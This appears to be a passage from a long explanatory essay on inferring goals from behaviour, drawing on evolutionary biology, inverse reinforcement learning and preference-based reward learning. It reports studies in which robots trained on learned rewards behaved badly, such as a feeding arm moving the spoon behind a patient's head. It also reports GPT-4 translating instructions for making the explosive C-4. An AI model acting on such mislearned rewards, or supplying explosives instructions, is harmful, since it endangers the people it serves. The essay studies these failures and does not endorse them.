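with a P-value of about 0.37, so the evidence for a relationship has gone. This formula doesn't subtract the means first, as an ordinary correlation would. Garland, Harvey and Ives (1992), in *Procedures for the Analysis of Comparative Data Using Phylogenetically Independent Contrasts*, explain that the analysis has to go through the origin. Otherwise the answer would depend on whether we happened to subtract B from A or A from B. Lewis uses the ordinary correlation and gets −0.69, which is not significant either.

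The strong correlation among the four species came almost entirely from one ancient split. Since then, X and Y have changed in the same direction in one pair of species and in opposite directions in the other.

To use the method, a biologist needs to know the family tree and its branch lengths. The traits should also change roughly as a random walk would. However, Díaz-Uriarte and Garland found in *Effects of Branch Length Errors on the Performance of Phylogenetically Independent Contrasts* that the method works fairly well even when these assumptions are wrong. Felsenstein also described a simpler option that a student had suggested to him. A biologist can compare two seals, two whales, two bats and so on, and count how often the two traits differ in the same direction. This requires much less knowledge of the tree but discards at least half of the data.

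Contrasts show whether two traits change together, but not whether a trait is near the best value for a species' environment. *A Cautionary Note on “A Cautionary Note …”* (Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard modern test of this. In its model, each species' trait moves towards an optimum set by its environment, but also changes at random. The biologist estimates an optimum for each kind of environment and checks whether the optima differ as the adaptive explanation predicts. In one study of only 12 species of tree frogs, the best model had two optima for the lowest temperature the frogs could tolerate, which helped explain how tropical frogs had colonised colder regions. The model also estimates a *half-life*, the average time a trait takes to get halfway from its ancestral value to a new optimum.

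### The dispute over Pareto task inference

Biologists recently disagreed sharply about a method that uses the shape of trait data to infer what organisms are optimized for. The method starts from the fact that no organism can be best at everything. For example, a beak that is ideal for cracking seeds is poor at picking up insects.

Suppose each task has one ideal set of trait values, called an *archetype*, and performance falls with distance from it. If the archetypes for two tasks are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), a bird at (4, 3) is 5 units from the first and 6.7 from the second. A bird at (4, 0) is 4 and 6 units away, so it is better at both tasks, and selection should favour it. Well-adapted birds from varied environments should therefore lie on the line between the archetypes. With three tasks they should fill a triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. Such a shape is a *Pareto front*, the set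 of forms that can't get better at one task without getting worse at another.

*Pareto task inference*, or ParTI, works in the opposite direction. The program reduces the data to a few dimensions, fits a triangle or similar shape, and tests whether the shape fits the real data better than shuffled data. It then finds features that are especially common near each corner, which researchers use to guess the task. Researchers have found such shapes in the beaks of Darwin's finches, the life histories of mammals, the shells of ammonites (extinct relatives of squid) and the gene activity of tumours.

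The theory predicts that optimized traits fill a triangle, but other processes can also produce triangles. Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, measured how often ParTI falsely detects optimization by running it on simulated traits that had evolved without selection or were random. A sound test should report optimization in about 5% of such data sets.

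| Simulated data | Data sets with significant "optimization" |
|---|---|
| 100 species related by a random family tree | 75 of 100 |
| 100 species all equally related | 0 of 100 |
| 1,000 individuals in three populations with little migration | More than 95% |
| The same, with ten times as much migration | 0 of 100 |
| 1,000 unrelated individuals, analysed in one fixed way | 4% |
| The same, analysed in 40 ways | 81% |

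The first two rows show the effect of shared descent. Close relatives resemble each other, so a few groups that drifted apart early can form the corners of a triangle. Populations within a species have the same effect. In every simulation with little migration, each corner matched one of the three populations. Looking for meaningful features at the corners did not expose the errors, because in 72 of the 75 false results from family trees, every corner had features of its own, even though those features had also evolved without selection.

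The last two rows show the effect of flexible analysis. Users of ParTI have to choose how to transform the data, which traits to leave out and how many dimensions to keep. Sun and Zhang varied only the rule for leaving out traits, and counted a data set as a false positive if any version of the analysis was significant.

They also ran ParTI on real data from 1,484 strains of yeast, each missing a different gene. It fitted a triangle to the strains' gene activity (P = 0.002), with corners that suggested mitochondrial function, carbohydrate metabolism and protein synthesis. Then they ran it on 1,484 repeated measurements of one unmodified strain, and it found nearly the same triangle and the same three tasks. The strains had no family tree that could explain the triangle, so Sun and Zhang suspected differences between laboratory batches. They acknowledged that flexible analysis probably contributed,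 because the result became significant only after they tried a couple of ways of preparing the data.

Sun and Zhang concluded that biologists should treat almost all published ParTI results as false until reliable methods confirm them. To support such a result, they wanted researchers to settle on the analysis in advance and show that optimization explains the variation left after accounting for descent. They also pointed to a newer method that takes the family tree into account, the flipping t-ratio test, which had shown no significant shape in the finches, mammals or ammonites.

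The group that developed ParTI called these criticisms "baseless". In *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (Adler, Tendler and colleagues, 2021), they objected that the flipping t-ratio test generates impossible comparisons, with trait values far outside the real range and triangles that were on average 13 times as large as the original.

Adler and colleagues offered their own control, SibSwap, which exchanges trait values only between species that share an immediate ancestor and shuffles each trait separately. For example, if two sister species have the values (2, 3) and (3, 1), swapping the second trait gives (2, 1) and (3, 3). If an old split in the family tree produced the triangle, these small swaps should hardly affect it. If the real data fit a triangle better than nearly all the swapped data, something other than old splits must have shaped them. The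 real data did fit better for both mammals (P = 0.024) and ammonites (P = 0.012).

They used a similar control for populations. Shuffling traits within each population left Sun and Zhang's simulated triangle almost unchanged (P = 0.09), while shuffling within ancestry groups destroyed a triangle found in brain tumours (P < 0.001). They responded to the concern about flexible analysis by saying that ParTI researchers had published only results that held under different reasonable analysis choices. The simulation shows how easily someone could search for a significant result, but it isn't evidence that anyone did.

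They also interpreted the yeast differently, suggesting that the three tasks could be real because the repeated cultures grew in slightly different conditions and yeast has evolved to adjust its gene activity to such differences. This is possible, but even then a researcher who attributed the spread between the tasks to the missing genes would be wrong, so one can infer little from the triangle alone. Among the 703 strains whose gene activity clearly differed from that of the unmodified yeast, ParTI found no significant triangle.

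Adler and colleagues' objection to the flipping t-ratio test seems strong, and SibSwap addresses shared descent. But passing SibSwap doesn't prove that selection shaped the traits. Shuffling each trait separately also breaks links that growth creates between traits, so those links might explain some of the differences between the real and shuffled data. Adler and colleagues also warn that other structures in data may produce the same shapes.

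The ammonites provide the best evidence for ParTI because they come closest to a repeated experiment. One mass extinction left five ammonite genera and a later one left two, and each time the survivors' descendants filled the same triangle again. Sun and Zhang accepted the logic of this test, but the flipping t-ratio result made them doubt the conclusion. A constraint could also explain the repetition. If ammonites could grow only certain shell shapes, the survivors' descendants would have filled the same region whatever selection favoured.

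Researchers still use the method, now mostly on single cells. *ParTIpy* (Schäfer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), which Adler co-authored, introduces a version that can handle millions of cells. It helps users choose the number of corners by measuring how much variation the shape explains, whether extra corners justify the added complexity, and whether the corners stay in place when the data are resampled. In an analysis of about 147,000 connective-tissue cells from 42 human hearts, the first two measures supported four corners, but Schäfer and colleagues chose three because one of the four was unstable.

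They also averaged the cells from each heart before comparing healthy hearts with diseased ones. This applies Felsenstein's lesson to cells by treating the data as 42 cases instead of 147,000. But a lasting difference between batches or family groups would also produce stable corners, so a stable corner is not necessarily an optimum. The article's main text starts from the assumption that cells are optimized. It doesn't describe SibSwap or ParTI's original significance test, and it doesn't cite the dispute. ParTIpy is therefore a good way to describe variation and suggest what cells may be doing, but its shapes should not count as evidence of optimization without further tests.

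### A thousand copies of one decision

Homes, offices and codebases also inherit traits from earlier ones, because builders reuse floor plans, offices copy one another's rules, and programmers start new projects from templates. Garland and colleagues note that contrasts suit any continuous trait that people or animals inherit, whether genetically or culturally. Using them on rooms and software is an extrapolation from biology.

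Suppose a builder puts up 1,000 flats from one plan, with the washing machine in the kitchen. The builder chose that location only once, perhaps to save on pipes, and the tenants didn't choose it at all. A robot that has seen all the flats might mistake this repetition for evidence that people strongly prefer to wash clothes in the kitchen.

Suppose 1,000 software projects wait 30 seconds by default for a server before giving up. A developer who needs a long wait would choose this number with probability 0.6, and one who doesn't care would choose it with probability 0.3. Each independent choice favours the explanation that the developers needed a long wait by 2 to 1, and ten independent choices favour it by 1,024 to 1. If all 1,000 projects copied the number from one template, the evidence is still only 2 to 1, and it concerns only whether the person who wrote the template needed a long wait.

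A copied default provides a little evidence about the people who keep it, because they would probably have changed it if it caused them serious trouble. But they may keep a default that is merely useless indefinitely.

Changes to the default are more informative. An agent could take eight templates and find two projects made from each, one that handles large uploads and one that doesn't, as in the comparison of two seals, two whales and two bats. If upload size made no difference, and the waiting times in each pair differed, there would be a 1 in 256 chance that the project with large uploads had the longer wait in all eight pairs. The agent should still check that the developers didn't copy the longer wait from one another.

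Version histories often record where a project came from, so an agent can sometimes trace a codebase's ancestry more accurately than a biologist can trace that of a group of animals. A household robot, by contrast, would have to ask who built the flat or what the previous tenant left behind.

Coding agents make independent cases harder to count. Zhu and colleagues found that agents tend to copy existing files, so a project that agents wrote may contain hundreds of copies of one early choice. Different agents also tend to make similar choices when they have no example to follow, so two projects that share no template may agree only because similar models wrote them.

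Flexible analysis is also a risk. A robot that compares two groups of homes on 40 unrelated features, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, has about an 87% chance of finding at least one false "significant" difference. Before looking at the data, it should decide which feature would differ if the supposed need were real.

### Watching the same person in different places

A robot can compare one person's behaviour across different environments instead of comparing different people. Even if the robot knows exactly how the person behaves in one environment, many reward functions fit that behaviour. Observing the person in a second environment can rule out most of them.

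In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. They proved that an observer who can freely change what each action leads to needs only a few well-chosen experiments to learn a rational agent's rewards as fully as behaviour allows. If the observer has only a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time works nearly as well as the best plan.

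*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao et al., 2021) shows that an observer can recover a noisily rational agent's rewards, up to an added constant, after seeing the same agent act in two sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience.

We can calculate the case of patience using the earlier example of the hall, carpet and kitchen. One reward function gave Alice 10 for reaching the kitchen. Another gave her 9 for stepping onto the carpet, −1 for staying there and nothing for the kitchen. Suppose she is on the carpet, β is 1, and she can either go straight to the kitchen or pause for one step first.

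| Discount factor | What pausing costs her if she wants the kitchen | What it costs her if she loves the carpet | Chance of going straight in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 73% under both |
| 0.8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 88% or 73% |

At a discount factor of 0.9, an observer could not tell whether Alice loves the kitchen or the carpet. If she is less patient one week, with a discount factor of 0.8, she will pause less often if she loves the kitchen, but her behaviour will not change if she loves the carpet. Going straight in on 18 of 20 visits that week would favour the kitchen by about 5.6 to 1. However, the observer has to know how patient she was, which is hard to find out in practice.

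Changing the layout helps for a similar reason. In the first house, the 9 units for leaving the hall go unnoticed because that step takes Alice onto the carpet, where she misses out on the 10 units for the kitchen. In a house where the same step leads outdoors, nothing cancels the 9 units, so she would go out far more often than someone who only wanted the kitchen.

This works only if the reward depends solely on Alice's action and where she takes it. If the reward can also depend on where she ends up, the 9 units could be limited to moves that end on carpet. Ng and colleagues proved that additions of that kind leave the best behaviour unchanged in every layout, so moving Alice to other houses would not reveal them, though a change in her patience could.

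*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) gives an exact test of whether two environments differ enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. In a single house with three states, the robot can choose any value for each state and still find rewards that fit the behavior it observes, so three numbers remain free. Two houses have six such numbers, but the same rewards must fit both. If this requirement fixes all but one of the six, the remaining number only adds the same constant to every reward, and the rewards are otherwise known. If the houses are identical, three numbers stay free, however long the robot watches.

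| Second set of observations | What it can add |
|---|---|
| More days in the same house | Better estimates of how often Alice does each thing |
| An identical house | The same as more days |
| A house where her actions have different results | Whether she wanted one result or something that came with it |
| The same house when she is in a hurry | Whether she values an immediate reward or a later one |
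| A home that someone copied from hers | Very little about what that person wants |

These results assume that Alice wants the same things everywhere, which is often false. She may keep her desk at work clear only because her employer requires it.

The results also assume that she works out afresh what to do in each place, which corresponds to Felsenstein's exception. But people bring their habits with them. Suppose that after a move, Alice's kitchen takes three months to get halfway from her old arrangement to the one that would suit her best in the new room. It will be about 21% of the way there after one month and about 94% after a year. A robot that studies the kitchen in the first month will mostly learn about her previous one. It would learn more from the few things she has already moved.

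## Separating a goal from effects that accompany it

If Alice always puts her armchair and her lamp together by the window, an observer who watches her furnish ten homes cannot tell which of the two she wants there. If she sometimes puts one of them elsewhere, the observer may be able to work it out statistically. Otherwise, the observer has to change something and see how she responds.

### Regression on correlated traits

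In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a way to separate a favoured trait from traits that occur with it. In *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, Svensson (2023) describes it as a constructive answer to Gould and Lewontin, because it let biologists measure selection instead of telling stories about it.

The method needs a record of each animal's traits and its success, such as whether it survived a storm. From this record the biologist calculates *s*, which holds one number for each trait, its covariance with relative success (an animal's success divided by the average). The biologist also calculates *P*, a table of how the traits vary with one another. The effects of the traits are then

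β = P⁻¹ s

Each number in β is a *selection gradient*. It estimates how much success changes with one trait when the other measured traits stay the same.

Suppose a storm hits a population of birds, and a biologist has measured their weight and wing length in standard deviations. The two traits have a correlation of 0.8. Only weight helps a bird survive, and each extra standard deviation of weight raises relative success by 0.5, so the true β is (0.5, 0).

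Heavy birds tend to have long wings, so wing length goes with survival as well. Its association is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which makes s equal to (0.5, 0.4). A biologist who looked at the traits one at a time would think that selection favoured both. The regression corrects this:

- weight: (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.18 / 0.36 = 0.5
- wing length: (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0 / 0.36 = 0

In Sober's terms, there was selection for weight and selection of long wings. But if the biologist never weighed the birds, the regression would give wing length an effect of 0.4, and the biologist couldn't detect the mistake from the data. That effect is large compared with published estimates. Svensson reports that the average gradient in the first major review of them was 0.16, and could be as low as 0.05 after allowing for sampling error.

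Correlated traits can also hide real effects. Lande and Arnold measured bugs that a storm had left on the shore of Lake Michigan and found selection gradients of −0.74 for wing length and 0.58 for the thorax. If only these two traits mattered and their correlation were 0.8, the thorax alone would have almost no association with survival (0.58 − 0.8 × 0.74 = −0.01).

The regression relies on exceptions, such as heavy birds with short wings, to separate the effects of the two traits. These exceptions become rarer as the correlation gets stronger. At a correlation of 0.8, estimating the gradients with the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many birds as it would if the traits were uncorrelated. At 1 there are no exceptions, the formula divides by zero, and many different gradients fit equally well. Shah and colleagues' program had the same problem if the train ran and a battery was missing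 in every history it considered.

An animal's general condition is a common unmeasured cause. A well-fed male might grow a longer tail and also attract more mates for other reasons, so tail length would predict mating success without affecting it. Biologists can include condition in the regression, but they can't always measure it. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) compare the regression with a method that directly estimates the genetic covariance between traits and fitness. That method isn't limited to measured traits, but it can't separate selection on a trait from selection on the traits that accompany it.

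The regression also assumes that each trait affects survival directly, not through another trait. Suppose long legs help a lizard survive only by making it fast. If the biologist includes both leg length and speed, the gradient for leg length will be zero, because longer legs make no difference among lizards that run equally fast. A biologist who concluded that leg length doesn't matter would be wrong. Applying the same reasoning to a home would lead us to dismiss a means as a side effect.

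### Learned rewards that follow the wrong feature

Programs that learn rewards from people's choices can make the same mistakes. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with three simulated robot arms. One had to reach a target, another feed a patient with a spoon, and the third scratch an itch on a patient's arm.

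The researchers chose the true reward for each task, so they could check what a program had learned. They recorded skilled and clumsy attempts and used the true reward to decide which attempt in each pair was better. A neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
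|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards favoured the bad behaviour, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave an average of 277 points to the robot trained on it and 124 to the robot that fed the patient properly.

In nearly all the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back also moved it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward moving the spoon back, and the robot carried it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the recordings of the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward. The robot folded its arm and spun, reaching speeds far beyond those in the recordings, where even a slight reward for speed added up to a large total.

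Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speed, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not fix the feeding robot, because that robot's main error concerned the position of the spoon, which was a relevant feature.

Hiding a relevant feature did more damage. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the network could observe the food on the spoon, but 4% of the time when it could not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn what the patient wanted, but not to feed the patient. Without that information, the network gave too much weight to the features it could observe, including some that were irrelevant to the task.

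The high accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal the problem, because these comparisons came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data and contained the same coincidences. When Tien and colleagues added random errors to the simulated preferences, the learned rewards remained accurate on such comparisons, but the robots did much worse. One set of models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. So when a robot sets aside details of a room to test a supposed goal, some of those details should come from circumstances where the goal and the effects likely to accompany it do not occur together.

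More recent work has tried to separate goals from the features that coincide with them. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained networks on pairs of attempts in which a simulated robot handled either the larger or the smaller of two cubes. The preferred attempt was always the one in which the robot handled the larger cube, which was always red for picking up and pulling, and blue for placing and pushing. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the networks still gave the better attempt a higher reward.

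Their remedy was to attach a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation of an attempt. The training then makes the part of the representation along that direction account for the preference, and pushes everything else towards making no difference. These are the results when the networks worked from images:

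| Training | Picking up | Pushing | Placing | Pulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, without reasons | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| All four tasks together, without reasons | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| All four tasks together, with reasons | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

A network trained only on pulling was wrong 95% of the time, so it had almost certainly learned to rely on colour. Training on all four tasks helped even without reasons, because the larger cube was not the same colour in every task. Adding reasons removed most of the remaining errors. In a version that used measurements instead of images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still raised accuracy on the picking-up task from 54% to 78%.

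These results are encouraging, but a computer supplied the reasons, and they were always true. A person might say they chose an armchair for comfort when they mostly liked its colour. Another remedy is to choose better questions. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, by Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, uses the model's uncertainty to select further comparisons, along with the fact that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

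### Blocking an effect or guaranteeing it

If two effects always occur together and nobody gives a reason, an observer has to interfere to tell which one is the goal. Compagno proposes blocking one of them. If a researcher bars athletes from competitions and they practise as much as before, that is evidence that they don't practise to win medals. Ideally the researcher would choose at random which athletes to bar, so that other differences between the groups don't matter.

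An ordinary causal experiment would instead stop people from practising and count their medals. It could show that practice leads to medals, but not that anyone practises to win them. In another of Compagno's examples, people turn on a stove to boil water. If someone insulates the pot so that the water can't heat up, they will stop turning the stove on, even though boiling water never causes a stove to turn on.

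*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys his neighbour's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

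The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if someone had already put them in the machine. The definition excludes outcomes the agent can't affect. If a viewer falls asleep with a video app running, the app's recommendation program does not intend the extra watch time, even if the program receives a reward for it.

People often act for several reasons, so they may still act even if they are guaranteed one of the outcomes they want. Ward and colleagues give the example of a woman who donates to charity to help people, look good to her friends and reduce her taxes, and who also ends up on a mailing list. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 5 units to her, the donation costs her 6, and the mailing list is worth nothing. Donating is then worth 15 − 6 = 9. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, keeping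 her money would be worth 5, so she would still donate. If she were guaranteed two, keeping it would be worth 10, so she would stop.

Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would make another action just as good. Here those sets are the three possible pairs of benefits. Each benefit belongs to at least one pair, so she intended all three benefits. She did not intend the mailing list, because adding it to a pair changes nothing.

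Criminal law sometimes uses a broader idea of intention. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) distinguishes *direct* intent, which covers what someone aims at, from *oblique* intent, which also covers side effects they know are almost certain. If someone blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, an English jury may find that they intended the passengers' deaths, even though killing them was not the aim. The broader idea makes sense for assigning blame, but a robot trying to learn what its owner wants needs the narrower one, because otherwise it would conclude that people who visit the dentist want pain.

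### Tests on learning agents and language models

An observer usually can't inspect an agent's beliefs and wishes, so Ward and colleagues give a version of their definition that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this version is equivalent to the original if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only when it benefits.

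The test identifies what an agent is acting on, but it can't rule out the anti-rational Alice, who would respond in the same way.

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when it got a coin early. It had therefore been running there to get the coin.

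They also tested the language model GPT-4 by changing details of a conversation:

- A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was aimed at getting the user medical help.
- The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, but kept going if the user said "apple".
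- In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey".
- A user asked for a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 provided it. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused.

Applied mechanically to the C-4 case, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In the second case, they allow that teaching the user may have been intentional. Either way, besides guaranteeing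 an outcome, the added sentence changed what the model knew or how it weighed its aims.

The paper shows single conversations with a model that is now old, so they illustrate the test but don't show how often it is right. The CoinRun results are more convincing because moving the coin changes little else.

### Telling a means from an end

Inferring a goal takes particular care when one effect of an action causes another. Suppose Alice waters a plant, which keeps it healthy, and the healthy plant shades the window. She might want only a healthy plant, or only the shade.

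Suppose that watering costs her 1 unit of effort, and that whichever effect she wants is worth 5 units. Watering is then worth 4 to her in both cases, so her ordinary behaviour can't reveal which one it is. An observer could make the following changes:

| Change | If she wants a healthy plant | If she wants shade |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic system keeps the plant healthy (supplies M) | Stops watering | Stops watering |
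| A disease will kill the plant whatever she does (blocks M) | Stops watering | Stops watering |
| Someone moves the plant away from the window (cuts the link from M to E) | Keeps watering | Stops watering |
| An awning shades the window (supplies E) | Keeps watering | Stops watering |

If an automatic system keeps the plant healthy, she will stop her efforts whether she wants the plant's health for itself or for the shade, because a healthy plant also provides the shade. This test can therefore show that the plant's health is a target, but not whether it is a means or an end. To find out which it is, a researcher can break the link between the plant's health and the shade, or supply the shade another way. Compagno gives similar advice about people who may take up sport either to lose weight or to be fit. Preventing weight loss would also prevent fitness, so the researcher should prevent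 fitness without preventing weight loss, for example with a diet that contains no protein.

Real people are less consistent than the table implies. If β is 1 and Alice decides separately each week, after the plant has moved she will water it 98% of the time if she wants a healthy plant and 27% of the time if she wants shade. Five weeks of watering would favour a healthy plant as her goal by about 650 to 1. A single missed week would favour shade by about 41 to 1, though she might have missed it for another reason, such as a holiday.

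If she wants both effects, she will keep watering after either of the last two changes, as would someone who wants only a healthy plant. Other actions may reveal the difference. For example, someone who also wanted shade might buy a blind after the plant was moved.

### Changing the tails of widowbirds

Biologists can change a trait and measure what happens to the animals' success, as the theoretical biologist Alan Grafen urged in 1988. According to Svensson, Grafen objected that Lande and Arnold's regression detects selection now in progress, while most biologists want to know what a trait is for. If nearly every animal already has the best version of a trait, there is little variation left to compare. Svensson fairly replies that the regression can also detect selection against individuals on both sides of an optimum, but it can do so only if enough of those individuals exist.

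The best-known experiment of this kind predates the regression. In *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, Andersson (1982) studied a bird of the Kenyan highlands whose males grow tails up to about half a metre long. Darwin had proposed that such ornaments evolve because females prefer them, but there was little experimental evidence for this from the wild. A correlation between tail length and mating success would not have settled the question, since healthier males might have had both longer tails and more mates.

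Stanford University's *Sexual Selection* describes the design. Andersson caught nine matched groups of four males, all with territories, and assigned the birds in each group at random:

1. One male had most of his tail cut off.
2. Another had those feathers glued on, which made his tail about 25 cm longer.
3. Another had his tail cut and glued back at its normal length.
4. The last received only identifying rings.

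Random assignment made tail length independent of the males' health and everything else about them. The bird with the restored tail controlled for any effects of cutting and gluing. In an interview with Sridhar (*Revisiting Andersson 1982*, 2017), Andersson recalls that he first planned to use only the ringed birds for comparison, but added this control because he worried that the operation itself might matter.

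Andersson counted the nests with eggs or young in each territory. The groups had not differed significantly in nest numbers before the operation. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests. Sober had answered Fodor by imagining a heart that pumped silently, whereas Andersson separated the traits in real birds.

The experiment also tested a rival explanation, that long tails help males compete with one another. Males with shortened tails kept their territories as long as the others did, which is evidence against that explanation. But each group had only nine birds, so the study could easily have missed a small difference.

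Females preferred tails longer than the natural length, so their preference can't be the only thing that determines tail length. Long tails probably have drawbacks that limit their length, such as the effort of growing and carrying them. The experiment also doesn't explain why females prefer long tails. Long tails may be a sign of a healthy father, or females may once have used them to recognise their own species. Andersson told Sridhar that the study had no evidence of paternity, because DNA tests were not yet available, and that nobody had since studied mate choice in this species.

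Related birds show why a regression and an experiment can give different answers. Male red-collared widowbirds have a long tail and a throat patch, or collar, that ranges from yellow to red. In *Sexual Selection of Multiple Ornaments in the Red-Collared Widowbird*, Pryke (2001) used a regression to find which traits affected how many nests a male acquired and how early. Tail length had an unusually strong effect, while the collar's size and colour had none.

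The collar helps males compete with one another for territories, though it could easily have been mistaken for a by-product. Males with territories had redder collars than males without them, and their collars were 60% larger. Pryke then altered the collars of wild males. Those with larger, redder collars established and kept territories, while most of those with small, orange or blackened collars failed. Females build their nests on these territories, so the males with nests to compare had already won a territory.

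A robot could make the same mistake in people's homes. If landlords may only rent out flats that have a working smoke alarm, every tenant the robot meets will have one, and comparing their flats would give no sign that anyone cares about smoke alarms.

### When interference misleads

All these tests assume that the agent notices the change. If the automatic system waters the plant at night without Alice's knowledge, she will keep watering it, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about the plant's health. Telling her about the system would solve this, but it could also affect her in other ways, such as making her stop watering to please whoever installed it.

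The change also has to last long enough. An awning put up for a week won't stop someone who is watering the plant for next summer's shade, and a person may keep up a habit for weeks after the reason for it has gone.

When an action has several reasons, each can be hard to detect. If the woman who gives to charity loses her tax deduction, donating is still worth 10 − 6 = 4, so she carries on. She would also carry on if she lost only one of the other benefits. Someone who blocked the benefits one at a time would therefore wrongly rule out all three as reasons. Blocking two together would stop her, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of effects. An action with ten effects has 1,023 possible sets, and Ward and colleagues admit that checking every relevant set is infeasible.

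Often the person is gone and nobody can test how they would respond, but an observer can look for a past change that serves as a test. Suppose a website's developers used to shrink every image before each release, which saved storage and made the pages load faster. The version history shows that they stopped the month storage became free, although smaller images would still have loaded faster. This suggests that saving storage was at least part of their reason, and that faster loading was not enough by itself. The evidence would be much weaker if the developer who shrank the images had left that same month.

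## Choosing whether to preserve, pursue or ask

After all these checks, a robot may still be unsure whether anyone wants a feature. It can leave the feature alone, remove it or produce more of it, and each choice needs a different amount of evidence. Suppose Alice has a row of dried poppy heads on her windowsill. She may be saving the seed, or she may have forgotten to throw them out. A small chance that she is saving seed is a good reason to leave the poppy heads alone, but not to cut more from the garden.

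### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Alice wants the poppy heads. Removing them gains 1 unit if she doesn't, because the windowsill is tidier, and loses 20 if she does. The options are then worth:

- Removing: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1
- Leaving: 0
- Asking first: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, minus the cost of asking

Asking avoids the loss of 20 because the robot will remove the poppy heads only if Alice says she doesn't want them. It is the best option if interrupting her does less than 0.9 units of harm. If it does more, the robot should leave the poppy heads alone. Removing them without asking is better than leaving them only if the chance that she wants them is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

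The robot needs much stronger evidence to cut more poppy heads. If cutting more gains 1 unit when she wants more and loses 3 when she doesn't, because it spoils the flower bed, the robot has to be more than 75% sure that she wants more. Even proof that she is saving seed would not be enough, since she may already have all she needs. Shah and colleagues had a similar doubt about their own program, which picked apples without being told to. They warned that a robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one Alice had set.

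The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. If Alice misunderstands the question 5% of the time, asking is worth about 0.76 before subtracting the penalty for asking, not 0.9. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026) uses a similar calculation for a program that builds block structures from incomplete instructions. A right guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and a question loses 5, so the program should ask unless its guess is at least 75% likely to be right. When an instruction leaves out the number of blocks, the program guesses correctly about 65% of the time. Guessing is then worth 3 points and asking is worth 5, provided the answer is reliable. But the language model that answers is given only the coordinates of the finished structure, not the original instruction, so it may lack the context to interpret a question.

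### When an instruction conflicts with the room

Alice will often have told the robot to do something already. An instruction usually calls for a change, which conflicts with an inferred reward that favours the room as it is. Shah and colleagues' weighted sum of the two was:

final reward = inferred reward + λ × stated reward

where λ sets how much the instruction counts. Suppose Alice tells the robot to clear her desk. Doing this carefully earns 5 units of stated reward, and doing it in a hurry earns 6. The inferred reward falls by 8 if the robot moves her papers, and by another 20 if it breaks the lamp, which it will do if it hurries. If λ is below 1.6, the robot leaves the desk alone. If λ is above 20, it hurries and breaks the lamp. The robot behaves well only for values in between, and another instruction would have a different range.

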